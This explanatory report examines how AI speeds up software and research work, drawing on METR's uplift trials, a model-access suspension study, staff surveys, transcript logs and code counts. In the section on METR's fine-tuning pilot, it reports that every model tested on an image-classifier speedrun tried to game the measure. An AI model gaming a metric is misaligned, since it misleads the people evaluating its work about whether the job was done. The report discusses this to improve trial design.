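METR compares value uplift with two kinds of speed uplift, one on the tasks people would do without AI (old tasks) and one on the tasks they choose when they have it (new tasks). In its simplest example, an engineer spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pull requests, at an hour each. AI halves the time for a pull request. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, and now produces four documents and eight pull requests.

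The old tasks would take eight hours without AI and six with it, a multiplier of 1.33. The new tasks would take 12 hours without AI and eight with it, a multiplier of 1.5. Value uplift lies between the two. If value is the square root of documents times pull requests, as METR assumes for illustration, it rises from 4 to 5.66, a factor of 1.41.

Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, prove that this order holds when people choose their tasks well and doubling every kind of output doubles the total value. With AI, the engineer could have produced 1.33 times the old mix in a day but chose a new mix, so the new mix must be worth at least 1.33 times as much as the old one. Before AI, the engineer could have produced two-thirds of the new mix in a day but chose the old mix. The old mix must therefore have been worth at least two-thirds as much as the new one, so value rose by a factor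 of at most 1.5.

The gap between the measures can become very large. METR calls a task a "Cadillac task" if someone does it only because AI has greatly reduced the effort it takes. One of *Formal Uplift*'s two authors started making personal apps when Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one from a single request. Each app would once have taken months, and the author had made almost none before, which suggests that they were not worth much.

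Suppose a developer spends seven hours a day on ordinary work that AI does not speed up, and one hour making two small tools with AI. Each tool would take 40 hours to make by hand but is worth only as much as one hour of ordinary work. This new mix of tasks would take 87 hours without AI, so speed uplift is 87 ÷ 8, or almost 11. It is worth as much as nine hours of ordinary work, so value uplift is 9 ÷ 8, or about 1.13.

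A longer horizon brings larger projects within the AI's reach, so speed uplift on new tasks could grow as fast as the horizon while value uplift barely increases. But large projects that were impractical before could also be very valuable, which the inequality allows. In METR's survey of technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent reported a 3x gain in speed but only a 1.4x to 2x gain in value, depending on the question.

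The tasks in METR's trials fall somewhere between the old and new ones, because developers chose them when AI was already available but had to be willing to do them without it. METR reported that some developers had shifted toward tasks that suit agents, so the time saved in its second trial may not match the value gained.

### A rehearsal with 200-hour agents

METR has also tried to find out what would hold its own staff back if horizons were much longer. Kwa (2026), the first author of METR's original time horizon paper, describes an exercise in which a manager and two researchers played themselves for two hours. They kept their current priorities but pretended to have agents with a horizon of about 200 hours. In the scenario, everyone outside METR still had the technology of February 2026, when the best horizon was about 12 hours.

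The players simulated two working days in half-day turns, entering their own actions and their agents' work in a spreadsheet. The agents succeeded half the time on clean, checkable tasks that would take a person 200 hours, and 80% of the time on 40-hour ones. Kwa, the game master, decided how well they had done on work that was harder to check.

Most of those involved estimated that they had worked three to five times faster than they would have with the February tools. The horizon was about 17 times longer. For a threefold speedup, Kwa calculates that

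speedup ∝ horizon^0.39

so each doubling of the horizon makes people about 31% faster. The fivefold estimate would give an exponent of about 0.57 and a 48% gain per doubling. Either way, uplift grows by roughly 0.4 to 0.6 of a doubling for each doubling of the horizon. This is roughly in line with the central estimates from METR's two trials, but the agreement means little, because those estimates are very uncertain and the exercise produced only people's guesses about imaginary work. Kwa warns that they may have been too optimistic, and considers the number less interesting than what slowed the players down.

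The agents carried out ideas almost as soon as the players had them, so the players spent their time understanding results or checking work. Nate Rush spent the first day sending prompts to improve METR's data collection. By the second day, just understanding what colleagues' agents had built kept Rush busy. Overnight, agents could do perhaps 200 hours of human work, but only on suitable jobs, such as improving a well-defined score. The players had to plan their projects so that such a job was ready each evening.

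Kwa then sketched a future METR research project that would take about 42 days but include only around eight hours of agent work, so making the agents twice as fast would save about four hours. Writing the evaluation software would take an agent three hours, compared with more than two weeks of work in 2024. Most of the remaining time would be spent waiting, including ten days for access to an unreleased model and 14 days for an AI company to review the findings.

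Kwa expects researchers to adapt by running several projects at once and starting long experiments before they know whether they need them. Agents could also spend more effort showing that their code does what the person asked, for instance by writing tests and noting where they implemented each requirement. Another METR researcher, Tom Cunningham, suggested having agents predict colleagues' comments or the results of a survey, so that a draft could be improved before anyone had to wait for the actual comments or results. These workarounds should make a given horizon more useful over time, but the size of the gain is hard to guess from a two-day simulation.

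### Slow growth or a sudden rise?

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) gives another reason to expect uplift to grow more slowly than horizons, even as people hand over longer tasks. Liang models a task as a series of small decisions. The AI cannot guess what the person wants for a fixed share of them, and the person must also inspect part of the output, so human effort grows in proportion to task length. In Liang's simulations, a more capable agent that caught most of its own errors cut human effort per decision by more than half, but a task twice as long still took twice the effort. In the earlier formula, c grows along with T, so longer tasks do not have a higher ceiling.

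Liang's model also predicts a sudden rise in uplift once the AI needs no guidance, checking or correction. Human effort then stops growing with the task and falls to a small fixed amount, with no intermediate stage. Liang calls this the model's sharpest prediction and the one most likely to be wrong. The change would be more gradual if one good instruction could settle many small decisions, or if an agent could learn what the person wants as it works.

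Amdahl's law leads to the same conclusion. If AI does a fraction f of the work almost instantly, the multiplier is 1 ÷ (1 − f), so raising AI's share from 50% to 90% raises the multiplier from 2 to 10, and raising it to 99% brings the multiplier to 100. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses this formula. It starts from an educated guess that AI could automate 25% to 50% of AI research and development in January 2026, a multiplier of 1.33 to 2. The automated share then follows an S-shaped curve as capability grows. Starting from 25%, four equal steps in capability would take the multiplier to 1.9, 3.5, 7.7 and 19. Each step would require somewhere between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms).

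Ending routine review could cause such an acceleration, as the two-hour task shows. Suppose that 0.1 of the 0.8 hours goes to instructions and 0.7 to review. A developer who skips review saves 0.7 hours, but each missed failure takes 20 hours to fix. Skipping review is faster once the AI fails less than 3.9% of the time.

| Time horizon | Failure rate | Multiplier with review | Multiplier without review |
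|---|---|---|---|
| 32 hours | 8.4% | 2.06 | 1.12 |
| 64 hours | 4.8% | 2.23 | 1.88 |
| 128 hours | 2.7% | 2.34 | 3.10 |
| 256 hours | 1.5% | 2.41 | 4.96 |
| 512 hours | 0.8% | 2.45 | 7.45 |

The uplift of a developer who always picks the faster method rises from 2.23 to 7.45 over three doublings of the horizon, a larger rise than over the previous six. The threshold of about 96% success is close to Becker's suggestion that an AI might have to be right 95% to 99% of the time before developers could accept its work without much checking. Uplift doesn't double each time the horizon does, because on this curve a doubling cuts failures by a factor of about 1.8. The curve is a guess at very high success rates, since METR says it has too few tasks to measure them.

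How abrupt the change would be depends partly on how people check. In Lijo's model, they gradually check less as errors become rarer. Each tenfold fall in the error rate cuts checking time by the same amount, about 11.5 minutes if an error takes five minutes to find, until checking is no longer worthwhile. But when Lijo tested an AI reviewer on financial briefs written by another AI, its behavior was closer to the pattern in the table. It checked nothing in three-quarters of its reviews when told that 2% of the drafts contained an error, but checked every figure when told that 10% or more did. The test used a single AI model with the costs of checking and of errors written into its instructions, so it is weak evidence about human developers.

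The reviewer also needed the true error rate. When Lijo told it that 3% of drafts had errors and the actual rate was 30%, wrong figures got through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. Developers have to find the error rate themselves by checking. To be 95% confident that failures are below the 3.9% threshold, a developer would have to review about 75 tasks of the same kind and find no failures. For two-hour tasks, that is about 50 hours of review. If each task takes a person a week, the 75 tasks would be well over a year of human work, and the developer might have to start again with a new model.

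## Can uplift be tracked by comparing a newer model with an older one?

A trial can measure how fast uplift grows, without asking anyone to give up AI, by randomly assigning each participant a newer or older model. In METR's first pilot of this design, people with Claude Fable 5 worked about 1.8 times as fast on a machine-learning task as people with Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. But when a government order took Fable 5 away from its users for 19 days in June 2026, the share of their proposed code changes that were merged into projects stayed nearly the same. Both results can be right, because the first comes from a hard optimization problem and the second mostly from changes that an older model could already make.

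### What a comparison between models measures

Dividing one model's speed multiplier by another's cancels the time without AI:

growth in the speed multiplier = time with the older model ÷ time with the newer model

If a task takes six hours with the older model and four with the newer, the multiplier has grown by a factor of 1.5, whether the task would take 10 hours by hand or 100. Even if engineers have become slower at working by hand, as *cyborg evals* argues, that can't affect a trial in which everyone uses one of the two models.

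Refusals should also be rarer, because a developer assigned the older model gives up much less than one assigned no model. The cost is easier to control too, since a trial that gives everyone eight hours costs the same per person whichever two models it compares, apart from the cost of running the models.

### METR's pilot on a fixed task

In the pilot, published on November 30, 2026, METR gave every participant the same task of making a fine-tuning script run faster. Fine-tuning is extra training that adapts an existing model to a particular use. METR randomly assigned participants to Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active human time. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after roughly 4.4 hours, a speedup of about 1.8 times, or 45% less time. METR released the result as a research note, which gets less review than its research posts.

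A script's running time is an objective score, but it does not convert directly into working time saved. If one group's script finishes in ten minutes and the other's in eight, we don't know how much faster the second group worked. METR therefore compared how long the two groups took to reach the same result.

The ratio depends on which level of performance we compare, because optimization often brings large gains early and smaller ones later. If the Opus 4.6 group had stopped improving after five hours, it would have reached its eight-hour result by then, and the fair ratio would be 5 ÷ 4.4, or 1.14. The ratio could also be higher at the level the Fable 5 group reached after eight hours, since the Opus 4.6 group might need 20 hours to match it, or might never do so. Ratios at several levels of performance would show whether 1.8 is typical of the task.

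The measure also counts only active human time. Speeding up training code takes many test runs, and a capable agent can start the next run without its user. A model that needs less attention will therefore score well even if the project takes just as many days. This helps a researcher who has other work to do in the meantime, but it helps less if they are waiting for the script.

People may not contribute much to such tasks. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* tested Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT 5.5 on a related problem with no person involved. The models had to cut the time needed to train a small image classifier to 94% accuracy on a single graphics chip. Fable 5 beat the record, but Opus 4.8 did not. If Fable 5 could also do most of METR's task alone, the 1.8 would mainly reflect the gap between the two models rather than the help they give a person. Running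 both models alone on METR's script would separate these two effects. All the models in the image-classifier experiment also tried to game the measure, so a trial like METR's has to check that a faster script still does the full job.

### The 1.8 beside the growth in time horizons

The suite that was used to estimate Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours can't measure Fable 5's well, because its measurements are unreliable above 16 hours. The next best option is to extrapolate from the trend. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026 and Fable 5 on June 9, 124 days later. The table shows how much time horizons would have grown in that time at three of METR's estimated rates.

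| Horizon doubling time | Expected growth in 124 days | Doublings of uplift per doubling of the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days (original trend since 2019) | 1.5× | 1.4 |
| 131 days (since 2023, newer suite) | 1.9× | 0.9 |
| 89 days (since 2024, newer suite) | 2.6× | 0.6 |

A factor of 1.8 is 0.85 of a doubling. At the two more recent rates, uplift on this task grew 0.6 to 0.9 times as fast as horizons, compared with roughly a third to a half on the central estimates from METR's earlier trials. This is the best sign so far that uplift can nearly keep pace with horizons. But the task closely resembles the machine-learning problems in METR's original horizon suite, so benchmark progress should be most likely to carry over to people's work here.

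The table assumes that both models sit on the trend line, but individual models often don't. Measuring the ratio directly would not help much now, since the interval for Opus 4.6 alone spans a factor of 12. Correcting the analysis can also change the ratio between two generations if the correction doesn't affect every model equally. When METR fixed a mistake in its modeling, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less (METR, 2026).

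### The 19 days without Fable 5

A US export control directive cut off all customers from Fable 5 on June 12, 2026, three days after the model's release. Access returned on July 1. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) treated the cutoff as a natural experiment. Because users lost access through an outside event rather than by choice, Hua could compare the same people with and without the model.

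Without such an event, a comparison between models can easily reflect differences between their users instead. Across seven days in July and August, developers merged 91.7% of the pull requests that named Opus 4.8, the older model, and 89.2% of those that named Fable 5. When Hua compared only pull requests by the same developer in the same repository, the gap shrank from 2.6 percentage points to 0.9 and was no longer statistically significant.

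The data come from public pull requests on GitHub. Claude Code adds a line naming the model to the commits it helps write, and some developers let that line carry over into the pull request description. Hua found 297 developers who used Fable 5 in its first three days, and compared them with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 in the same weeks and never used Fable 5. Opus 4.8, the strongest model still available during the suspension, scored 69.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software problems, compared with 80.0% for Fable 5.

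The main outcome is the share of pull requests that developers merged within seven days of opening them. Hua estimated the effect with a regression:

Y = α + γ + β₀ × P0 + β₁ × P1 + β₃ × P3 + ε

Y is 1 for a pull request merged in time and 0 otherwise. Each developer has their own α, which accounts for lasting differences between people, and each day has its own γ, which accounts for anything that affected everyone that day. The three P terms apply only to Fable 5 users and mark pull requests opened before the release (P0), during the first three days (P1) and after access returned (P3). The suspension is the baseline period. The effect of having Fable 5 is the average of β₁ and β₃.

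That average was +1.4 percentage points, with an interval of −1.4 to +4.3. Developers with access to Fable 5 used it for 82% of their pull requests in the first three days but only 27% after it returned, perhaps partly because subscribers could at first use no more than half of their weekly limit on it. Scaling up the average to account for this partial use gives +2.7 points for each pull request that used Fable 5, with an interval of −2.6 to +8.0. As a check, Hua compared two periods when nobody had the model, the weeks before the release and the suspension. They differed by 2.6 points, which could be chance but shows that differences of this size can arise without any change of model.

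Hua also looked at eight upgrades within Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet families between February and September 2026, and pooled the five that had enough suitable data and had not been explored in advance. These five cover 1,208 developers and 15,442 pull requests. The developers chose when to switch, so this comparison is more open to confounding, but it is also much more precise.

| Outcome | Effect of a better model | 95% interval |
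|---|---|---|
| Merged within seven days, access to Fable 5 | +1.4 points | −1.4 to +4.3 |
| Merged within seven days, after an upgrade | −0.9 points | −1.9 to +0.2 |
| Merged pull requests per week, after an upgrade | +2.4% | −4.9% to +10.2% |
| Pull requests with a failed automated check, after an upgrade | +0.3 points | −1.4 to +2.0 |

The weekly figure compares developers who switched with developers who did not, over six upgrades. None of the four results in the table is statistically significant. In one of Hua's many other checks, the merge rate within the same repository fell slightly after upgrades. In another, there was a gain of 3.6 points from Fable 5 when every developer counted equally, however many pull requests they opened. Both results only just reached significance, and Hua did not adjust for the number of tests, so neither deserves much weight.

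### What the merge rate can't show

Developers who switched models were already merging 94.5% of their pull requests in the week before the upgrade, so even a perfect model could have added only 5.5 percentage points. Of these developers, 84% had no unmerged pull requests and therefore no room to improve. Hua therefore also examined the share merged within one hour of opening, which started at about 75%, and found no change there either. The weekly count of merged pull requests is the most useful outcome because it has no ceiling, and it suggests that the average upgrade did not raise output by more than about 10%.

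A merge also doesn't show that anyone else approved of the code. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the developer who opened the pull request also merged it in 95% of cases, and 90% had no approval from another account. Hua points out that if models differ mainly in how their work fares when somebody else reviews it, the estimates will be too small. Still, there is no sign that the code got worse while the merge rate held steady. Developers later reverted about 0.3% of merged pull requests with both Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, although these numbers are too small to reveal much.

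Low coverage is a bigger weakness. Only about 1% of merged Claude Code pull requests name the model in their description. During the suspension, only 84 of the 253 Fable 5 users who were still active opened any pull request with a line crediting Claude, so the main estimate for that period covers about 7% of their work. Hua repeated the analysis on all pull requests these developers opened and found a change of +0.5 points. But only 14% of these pull requests named Fable 5 in the first three days, and only 2% did after its return, so this broader analysis could hardly have detected an effect.

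None of these figures measures time. A developer who finished the usual pull requests faster and spent the saved time in meetings would show no change in them. Hua acknowledges that measuring time saved would require a randomized trial.

### Starting to use an agent matters more than upgrading it

Microsoft engineers who started using a command-line coding agent in January 2026 merged an estimated 24% more pull requests than they would have without it (interval 14.5% to 33.7%), according to *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026). The study covered engineers who used Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI in the week of January 5. It compared their output over the next 115 days with a forecast of their output without the agents, based on 15 months of earlier data and the output of colleagues who never used either tool.

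That gain is ten times Hua's central estimate for a model upgrade. The factor of ten is rough because the two studies cover different people and count merges over different periods. The Microsoft engineers chose to adopt the agents, and they may have been about to become more productive anyway. A test with a false start date in October 2025 found no gain, which makes that explanation less likely. Microsoft's engineers also already had Copilot in their code editors, so the gain isn't measured against working without AI.

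If better models quickly raised output, the gain should have grown as new models came out. It was 29% in February, the month Anthropic released Opus 4.6, and 20% in March and April. These figures don't show growth, though their intervals overlap a lot, and Murphy-Hill and colleagues interpret them as a steady gain that doesn't wear off.

The choice of tool may matter as much as the model it runs. Engineers who used only Copilot CLI merged 25% more in weeks they used it than in weeks they didn't, compared with 11% for those who used only Claude Code. Different engineers used each tool, so the difference may come from the people or their projects. The researchers also work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, the maker of Copilot. Still, the difference is a reason to use the same tool for both models in a trial that compares them.

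### Why the pilot and the shutdown study disagree

Part of the difference comes from which models were compared. METR compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.6, which scored 53.4% on SWE-Bench Pro, a gap of 26.6 points. The gap in the shutdown study was 10.8 points. Two other Opus models came out between Opus 4.6 and Fable 5, so METR's comparison spans three steps. A 1.8-fold gain over three equal steps would be about 22% per step. This is still well above the 10% limit on the weekly count, so the smaller gap between models in the shutdown study can't explain the whole disagreement.

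Slow review, which can limit how far faster coding raises output, is a poor explanation for these data because developers mostly merged their own work, and the median pull request took less than half an hour from opening to merging. Hua attributes the result to developers mostly giving agents tasks that the older model can already do. This fits the high merge rates and the pull request descriptions, which showed no sign of harder work after an upgrade. The descriptions were about as long as before and mentioned about as many files.

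A fine-tuning script is different because there is always a faster version to look for, so a better model has room to show its advantage. A computer can also check the script's running time, which makes such problems easy to train models on. In a developer's ordinary work, success is more often vague or slow to confirm, and training models for that is harder, as Newsroom America notes.

Results from other studies of newer models lie in between. Hua cites an experiment by Merali (2025) in which people did set tasks in consulting, data analysis and management with models of different abilities. Each year of model progress cut their time by about 8%, making them about 1.09 times as fast. METR's pilot found a far larger gain between models released only four months apart. The gain seems to depend heavily on the kind of work, and one optimization task is a poor guide to the rest of a developer's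 job.

### Multiplying the comparisons into a series

Researchers could repeat the trial for each new model and multiply the results. The numbers for models B, C and D here are invented:

| Model | Speed compared with the model before it | Speed compared with model A |
|---|---|---|
| A | – | 1 |
| B | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| C | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| D | 1.5 | 3.5 |

Nobody has to work with a model more than one generation old, and the last column shows growth over the whole period, which can be compared directly with growth in time horizons. However, the margins of error also multiply. Hua's upgrades include five consecutive Opus models after Opus 4.5, ending with Opus 5.5. Applying the average gain of 2.4% to each step gives 13% more merged pull requests per week by the end, with a range from 22% fewer to 63% more. Even a 63% increase is only 0.7 of a doubling. About ten months separate the first and last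 models, long enough for time horizons to double 2.3 times at METR's post-2023 rate. By this measure, output lagged far behind time horizons, though the measure counts pull requests instead of hours saved and covers only the first week after each release.

The series shows how much faster D is than A, but not whether either is faster than working without AI. If A had the multiplier of 0.84 from METR's first trial, D would have 2.9. If A had the returning developers' 1.22, D would have 4.3. The growth is the same in both cases, so a series without a no-AI baseline can still show whether uplift keeps pace with horizons. Finding out whether researchers have reached some absolute level, such as twice their unaided speed, requires measuring or estimating an unaided time at least once. For example, *we need to get serious about uplift studies* estimates that a basic JavaScript interpreter would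 take an engineer with 2022 tools 80 hours. If that guess were 30% too high, every multiplier in the series would be 30% too high, but the growth rate would still be right.

No single task can serve for long. A job that takes eight hours with model A takes 2.3 with model D, and after a few more generations most of the remaining time would go into writing the instructions. The researchers would then have to switch to harder tasks, and the result can depend on when they switch. Suppose two tasks take these times:

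| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task one | 8 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| Task two | 8 hours | 8 hours | 4 hours |

Model C is twice as fast as model A on both tasks. Model B is as fast as C on task one but only as fast as A on task two. If the researchers use task one to compare A with B and task two to compare B with C, the series shows a gain of 2 × 2, or 4. If they swap the tasks, it shows 1 × 1, or no gain. Using both tasks at every step and taking the geometric mean gives the correct gain, 2. A set of overlapping tasks would therefore make the series much more reliable, but it multiplies the cost, since each participant can do each task only once.

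Participants also need equal practice with both models, which random assignment doesn't ensure. Opus 4.6 was almost ten months old when METR published its pilot. People used to newer models may give an older one tasks that are too hard for it and then lose time fixing the results, which would make the newer model's advantage look larger than it was when developers switched. Testing a model on its release day has the opposite problem, because nobody has learned what it can do. METR could let participants practice with their assigned model for a few days first, but it would have to pay them for more hours.

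A series of such comparisons would still leave out some real growth in uplift. Developers got faster with AI during 2025 and 2026 partly because they learned to run several agents at once and to give better instructions. A trial that compares two groups with the same practice and tools can't measure that gain, because the groups differ only in the model they use.

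## What do surveys, work logs and code counts say about uplift over time?

Surveys, work logs and code counts all suggest that uplift was higher in 2026 than in 2025, but their estimates of the increase differ. Technical workers told METR in early 2026 that AI doubled the value of their work, and recalled that it had multiplied that value by only 1.3 a year earlier. At Anthropic, the amount of code each person merged more than tripled in two quarters. For a baseline, these measures use a worker's guess, a language model's guess or a company's output in an earlier year, rather than people assigned to work without AI.

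### METR's survey of technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 people in technical jobs. Academics and PhD students were the largest group, with 129 people, followed by 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 48 founders or managers. One question concerned speed, meaning how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI. The median answer was 3x. METR also asked about value, because people with AI often take on jobs that would be slow by hand but don't matter much. As the Financial Times' *Are we thinking about AI and productivity all wrong?* reports, it asked respondents:

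- how many people with the same skills but no AI their team would have to hire to replace them
- how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's
- what fraction of their current value they could still produce if they lost their AI tools.

The median answers to these questions ranged from 1.4x to 2x. The months and fraction questions gave different answers, although METR had expected them to be equivalent, since someone who could still produce half the value should need two months to match last month's work. According to the Financial Times, the fraction question gave the lowest figures. The number of replacements wasn't clearly the highest, although METR had expected it to be because several people lose time coordinating. Changing the question can therefore move the median by about 40%, nearly as much as the whole increase that respondents recalled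 over a year.

METR found respondents on GitHub, in academic directories, on X and among its own staff and their contacts. Only about 2% of the people it emailed took part, so those who did may think about AI more than most. METR paid about 70% of respondents, $200 on average. Respondents had been programming for an average of 12 years but had used AI agents for only seven months. Reported gains were higher among people who used AI more or had more experience with it, and lower among those who spent less time coding. If heavy users were also more likely to answer, the median reported gains are too high for technical workers in general.

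To catch careless answers, METR gave each respondent points for contradictions. Respondents whose speed and value answers disagreed about whether AI helped at all got at least three points, and those whose months and replacements answers differed by a factor of three got one point. METR removed the 10 of 359 respondents who had more than five points. The remaining answers to the value questions correlated moderately with each other. But about two-thirds of respondents had at least one flag, most often because the shares of working time they reported added up to an impossible total. These checks also can't catch respondents who are consistent but mistaken about AI.

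METR employees gave lower value estimates than any other group in the survey. They know about the early-2025 trial, in which developers believed AI was speeding them up while it slowed them down. Knowing this may have made their answers more accurate, or too cautious. They may also do work that AI helps with less. METR leans weakly toward the view that knowing about the trial made their answers more accurate.

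METR then looked closely at the seven people who had answered 10x or more to at least two value questions. It was confident that two of them, whose public work it could see, had overstated their gains. Two more described feats that METR doubted current agents could manage. One seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR suspected that the gain was more in quantity than in value. It knew too little about the other two to judge. These are the most extreme answers, so they don't show that a typical answer of 2x is inflated, and METR considers averages of 2x plausible. It also thinks people might have given lower answers if they had thought for longer.

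### A series from memory

METR also asked one of the value questions about the past and the future. The median answer was 1.3x for March 2025, 2x for March 2026 and 2.5x for March 2027. Respondents thus thought uplift had grown by 54% in a year and expected it to grow by another 25% in the next.

The same people gave all three answers on the same day, and only one answer describes the present. Someone who feels that AI has improved a lot will put last year's figure below this year's, whatever they would have said at the time. A repeated survey would record each estimate before the respondent had seen the next generation of models. The expectation of a rise is so strong that METR's data checks treated an estimate that fell from one year to the next as a possible sign of bad data. METR removed too few people for this rule to have affected the medians much.

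The figure for March 2025 does agree with what developers said at the time. Participants in METR's first trial expected a multiplier of about 1.3 before their tasks, so the survey's respondents may remember their impressions of AI's usefulness quite well, even if those impressions were inaccurate.

If people overestimate uplift by the same proportion every year, the error cancels out and the 54% growth is right. Uplift has grown faster than that if they have become better judges since 2025, and more slowly if they have become more enthusiastic. METR would like to repeat the survey with the same participants, which would produce a real time series and show whether the 2.5x forecast matches what they report in 2027.

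Some companies already publish new figures every quarter. DX, which sells software for tracking developers' productivity, put the average time saved with AI coding tools at 3.9 hours a week in its first-quarter report and at over six hours in its second-quarter report. In a 40-hour week, that increase of more than half raises the multiplier only from about 1.10 to 1.15, because the developer gets 46 hours' worth of work done instead of 43.9. DX adds that the saved hours are not yet visibly producing new value for companies.

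### Anthropic's surveys of its own staff

Anthropic has asked its employees about successive models, with different questions and groups of people each time:

| Survey | Respondents | Median uplift | Mean uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, late 2025 | Fewer than 20 | 2x | Over 3x |
| Claude Opus 4.6, early 2026 | Fewer than 20 | 2x | 2.5x |
| Claude Mythos Preview, March 2026 | 130 | About 4x | – |

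The Opus 4.5 figures describe heavy users and come from a thread that wunan relayed on the forum LessWrong. The thread's author suspected that the estimates were inflated. Answers for Opus 4.6 ranged from 1.3x to 8x. In a group this small, one person answering 8x instead of 2x raises the mean by at least 0.3, so the lower mean for Opus 4.6 is not evidence that uplift fell. The median was the same for both models, although Opus 4.6's time horizon was more than twice as long.

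The median then doubled within about two months. Mythos Preview was a much stronger model, but Anthropic had also polled people across its research teams instead of just a handful, and had defined the comparison more carefully. *When AI builds itself* says the 130 respondents compared their output with what they would have produced without any AI, on projects they would have worked on regardless. This wording should exclude side projects that exist only because AI made them easy. Anthropic expects that the true uplift was "somewhat lower" than 4x, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the definition. It also cites METR's research on how developers overestimate AI's help.

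*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, proposes reading a 4x gain literally, to mean that Anthropic would be indifferent between having its AI tools and having technical staff who each did four hours of work in every hour. The essay argues that if this were true, people should expect powerful AI much sooner. It also says that Anthropic left unclear what it meant by productivity and how far it endorsed the number.

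In May 2026, METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that argued Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence on the question because it had too few respondents and its answer options were too coarse. METR also objected to how Anthropic had framed the questions. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the report's conclusion, but because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence.

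Like METR's recalled series, an older survey relies on people's memories. In 2025, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* asked staff to estimate, in bands of 20 percentage points, what share of their work had involved AI 12 months earlier. Anthropic could avoid this problem by asking a fixed group of employees the same questions after every release. METR also recommends asking managers, who may be better placed than employees to judge what AI adds to the employees' work.

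### Time saved in METR's own work logs

Work logs remove some of the guesswork because they record when people were using AI. In February 2026, METR published an analysis of 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven members of its technical staff had produced in January. For each person and day, METR divided the estimated time the work would have taken without AI by the time the person spent on it with AI, and called the result a time savings factor.

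The analysis measures time with AI by splitting the day into ten-minute windows and counting every window in which the person typed at least one message. A window counts only once, even if the person was running several agents in it. This avoids the problem in METR's second trial, where developers could log the same hours for two tasks. The method isn't exact, since a person who types one message and then spends half an hour reading the result gets credit for only ten minutes of work.

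Logs can't record how long the work would have taken without AI, so a language model estimated it. GPT-4o first condensed each transcript into a summary and the code changes. GPT-5 then judged which requests had succeeded and estimated how long that work would have taken an experienced engineer with full knowledge of the project. Its instructions were to ignore failed or abandoned requests, time spent setting up agents, and fixes for trivial bugs the agent had introduced.

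METR's researcher checked the judge against 34 estimates collected from colleagues. The judge was usually within a factor of two to three of these estimates, and the correlation between the two sets was 0.83 on a logarithmic scale. That is accurate enough to distinguish a factor of 1 from a factor of 10, but not 3 from 5.

| Staff member | Factor | Main agents running at once | Hours a day with Claude Code |
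|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11.6 | 2.32 | 11.3 |
| B | 6.3 | 1.52 | 4.1 |
| C | 5.1 | 1.40 | 3.9 |
| D | 3.9 | 1.17 | 2.0 |
| E | 3.3 | 1.19 | 3.0 |
| F | 3.2 | 1.26 | 3.2 |
| G | 2.1 | 1.05 | 1.3 |

Including margins of error, the factors range from about 1.5 to 13. People who ran more agents in parallel tended to have higher factors. Staff member A often had more than ten terminal sessions open, wrote detailed plans in advance, and sometimes left agents to work alone for one to three hours. Parallel work can't explain the whole difference, because dividing each factor by the average number of main agents still leaves a range of 2.0 to 5.0. Staff member A may also have given the agents more suitable work or written better instructions, but seven people are too few to separate these explanations.

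The researcher calls the factor a "soft upper bound" on uplift, and there are several reasons to think it is well above the real figure. One is that people use AI for work they wouldn't otherwise do. Such work made up 3.5 of one staff member's eight pull requests, and about 47% of the time all eight were estimated to take without AI. If the extra work was worth nothing, a factor of 4 for that person would fall to about 2.1.

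The judge also tends to overestimate how long tasks would take without AI. Its estimates were usually longer than those of METR's staff, who are faster at their own specialties than a general "experienced engineer". It may also count a request as successful when the user gave up and closed the session. When several staff members estimated their own daily speedups, every estimate was below the factor from the transcripts.

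The transcripts also leave out work done outside Claude Code. Someone who spends four hours with Claude Code at a factor of 4 and four hours in meetings does 20 hours' worth of work in eight, for an overall multiplier of 2.5. The bound is only "soft" because AI might help even more with work outside Claude Code, although the researcher doubts that it did for these seven people.

All the transcripts come from one month, so they can't be used to measure growth. Epoch AI uses a similar judge on pull requests to estimate how long one experienced engineer without AI would need to produce exactly the code that was merged. Projects keep their code history for years, so this method can produce estimates over time. But the history doesn't show how long people worked on each change, so the estimates measure output, not time saved.

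### From eight times the code to twice the research

Companies have counted code for longer than they have surveyed people about AI. Anthropic says that the lines of code each engineer merged per day stayed constant from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025, and reached eight times the 2024 level in the second quarter of 2026. It calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa infers from the figure that researcher uplift is probably above 2x, meaning that researchers would have to work more than twice as fast at everything they do to match AI's help.

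The argument treats research as the product of two ingredients, code and everything else, such as thinking, writing and running experiments. Suppose that researchers spent a share β of their time coding before AI, and that AI multiplies their code output by M but does nothing for the rest. Economists' simplest formula for combining two ingredients, the Cobb-Douglas function, then gives

researcher uplift = M^β

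With M = 8 and β = 0.5, uplift is the square root of 8, or 2.83.

This formula fixes how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, which nobody knows for AI research. Kwa therefore switches to a more general function with a parameter σ for how easily one ingredient can replace the other. At σ = 0 code is useless without a matching amount of other work, at σ = 1 the function is the Cobb-Douglas one again, and at high values code can stand in for most other work. If U is researcher uplift and g is how many times more code a researcher writes per hour of coding, then

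U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

M = g^σ ÷ U^(σ−1)

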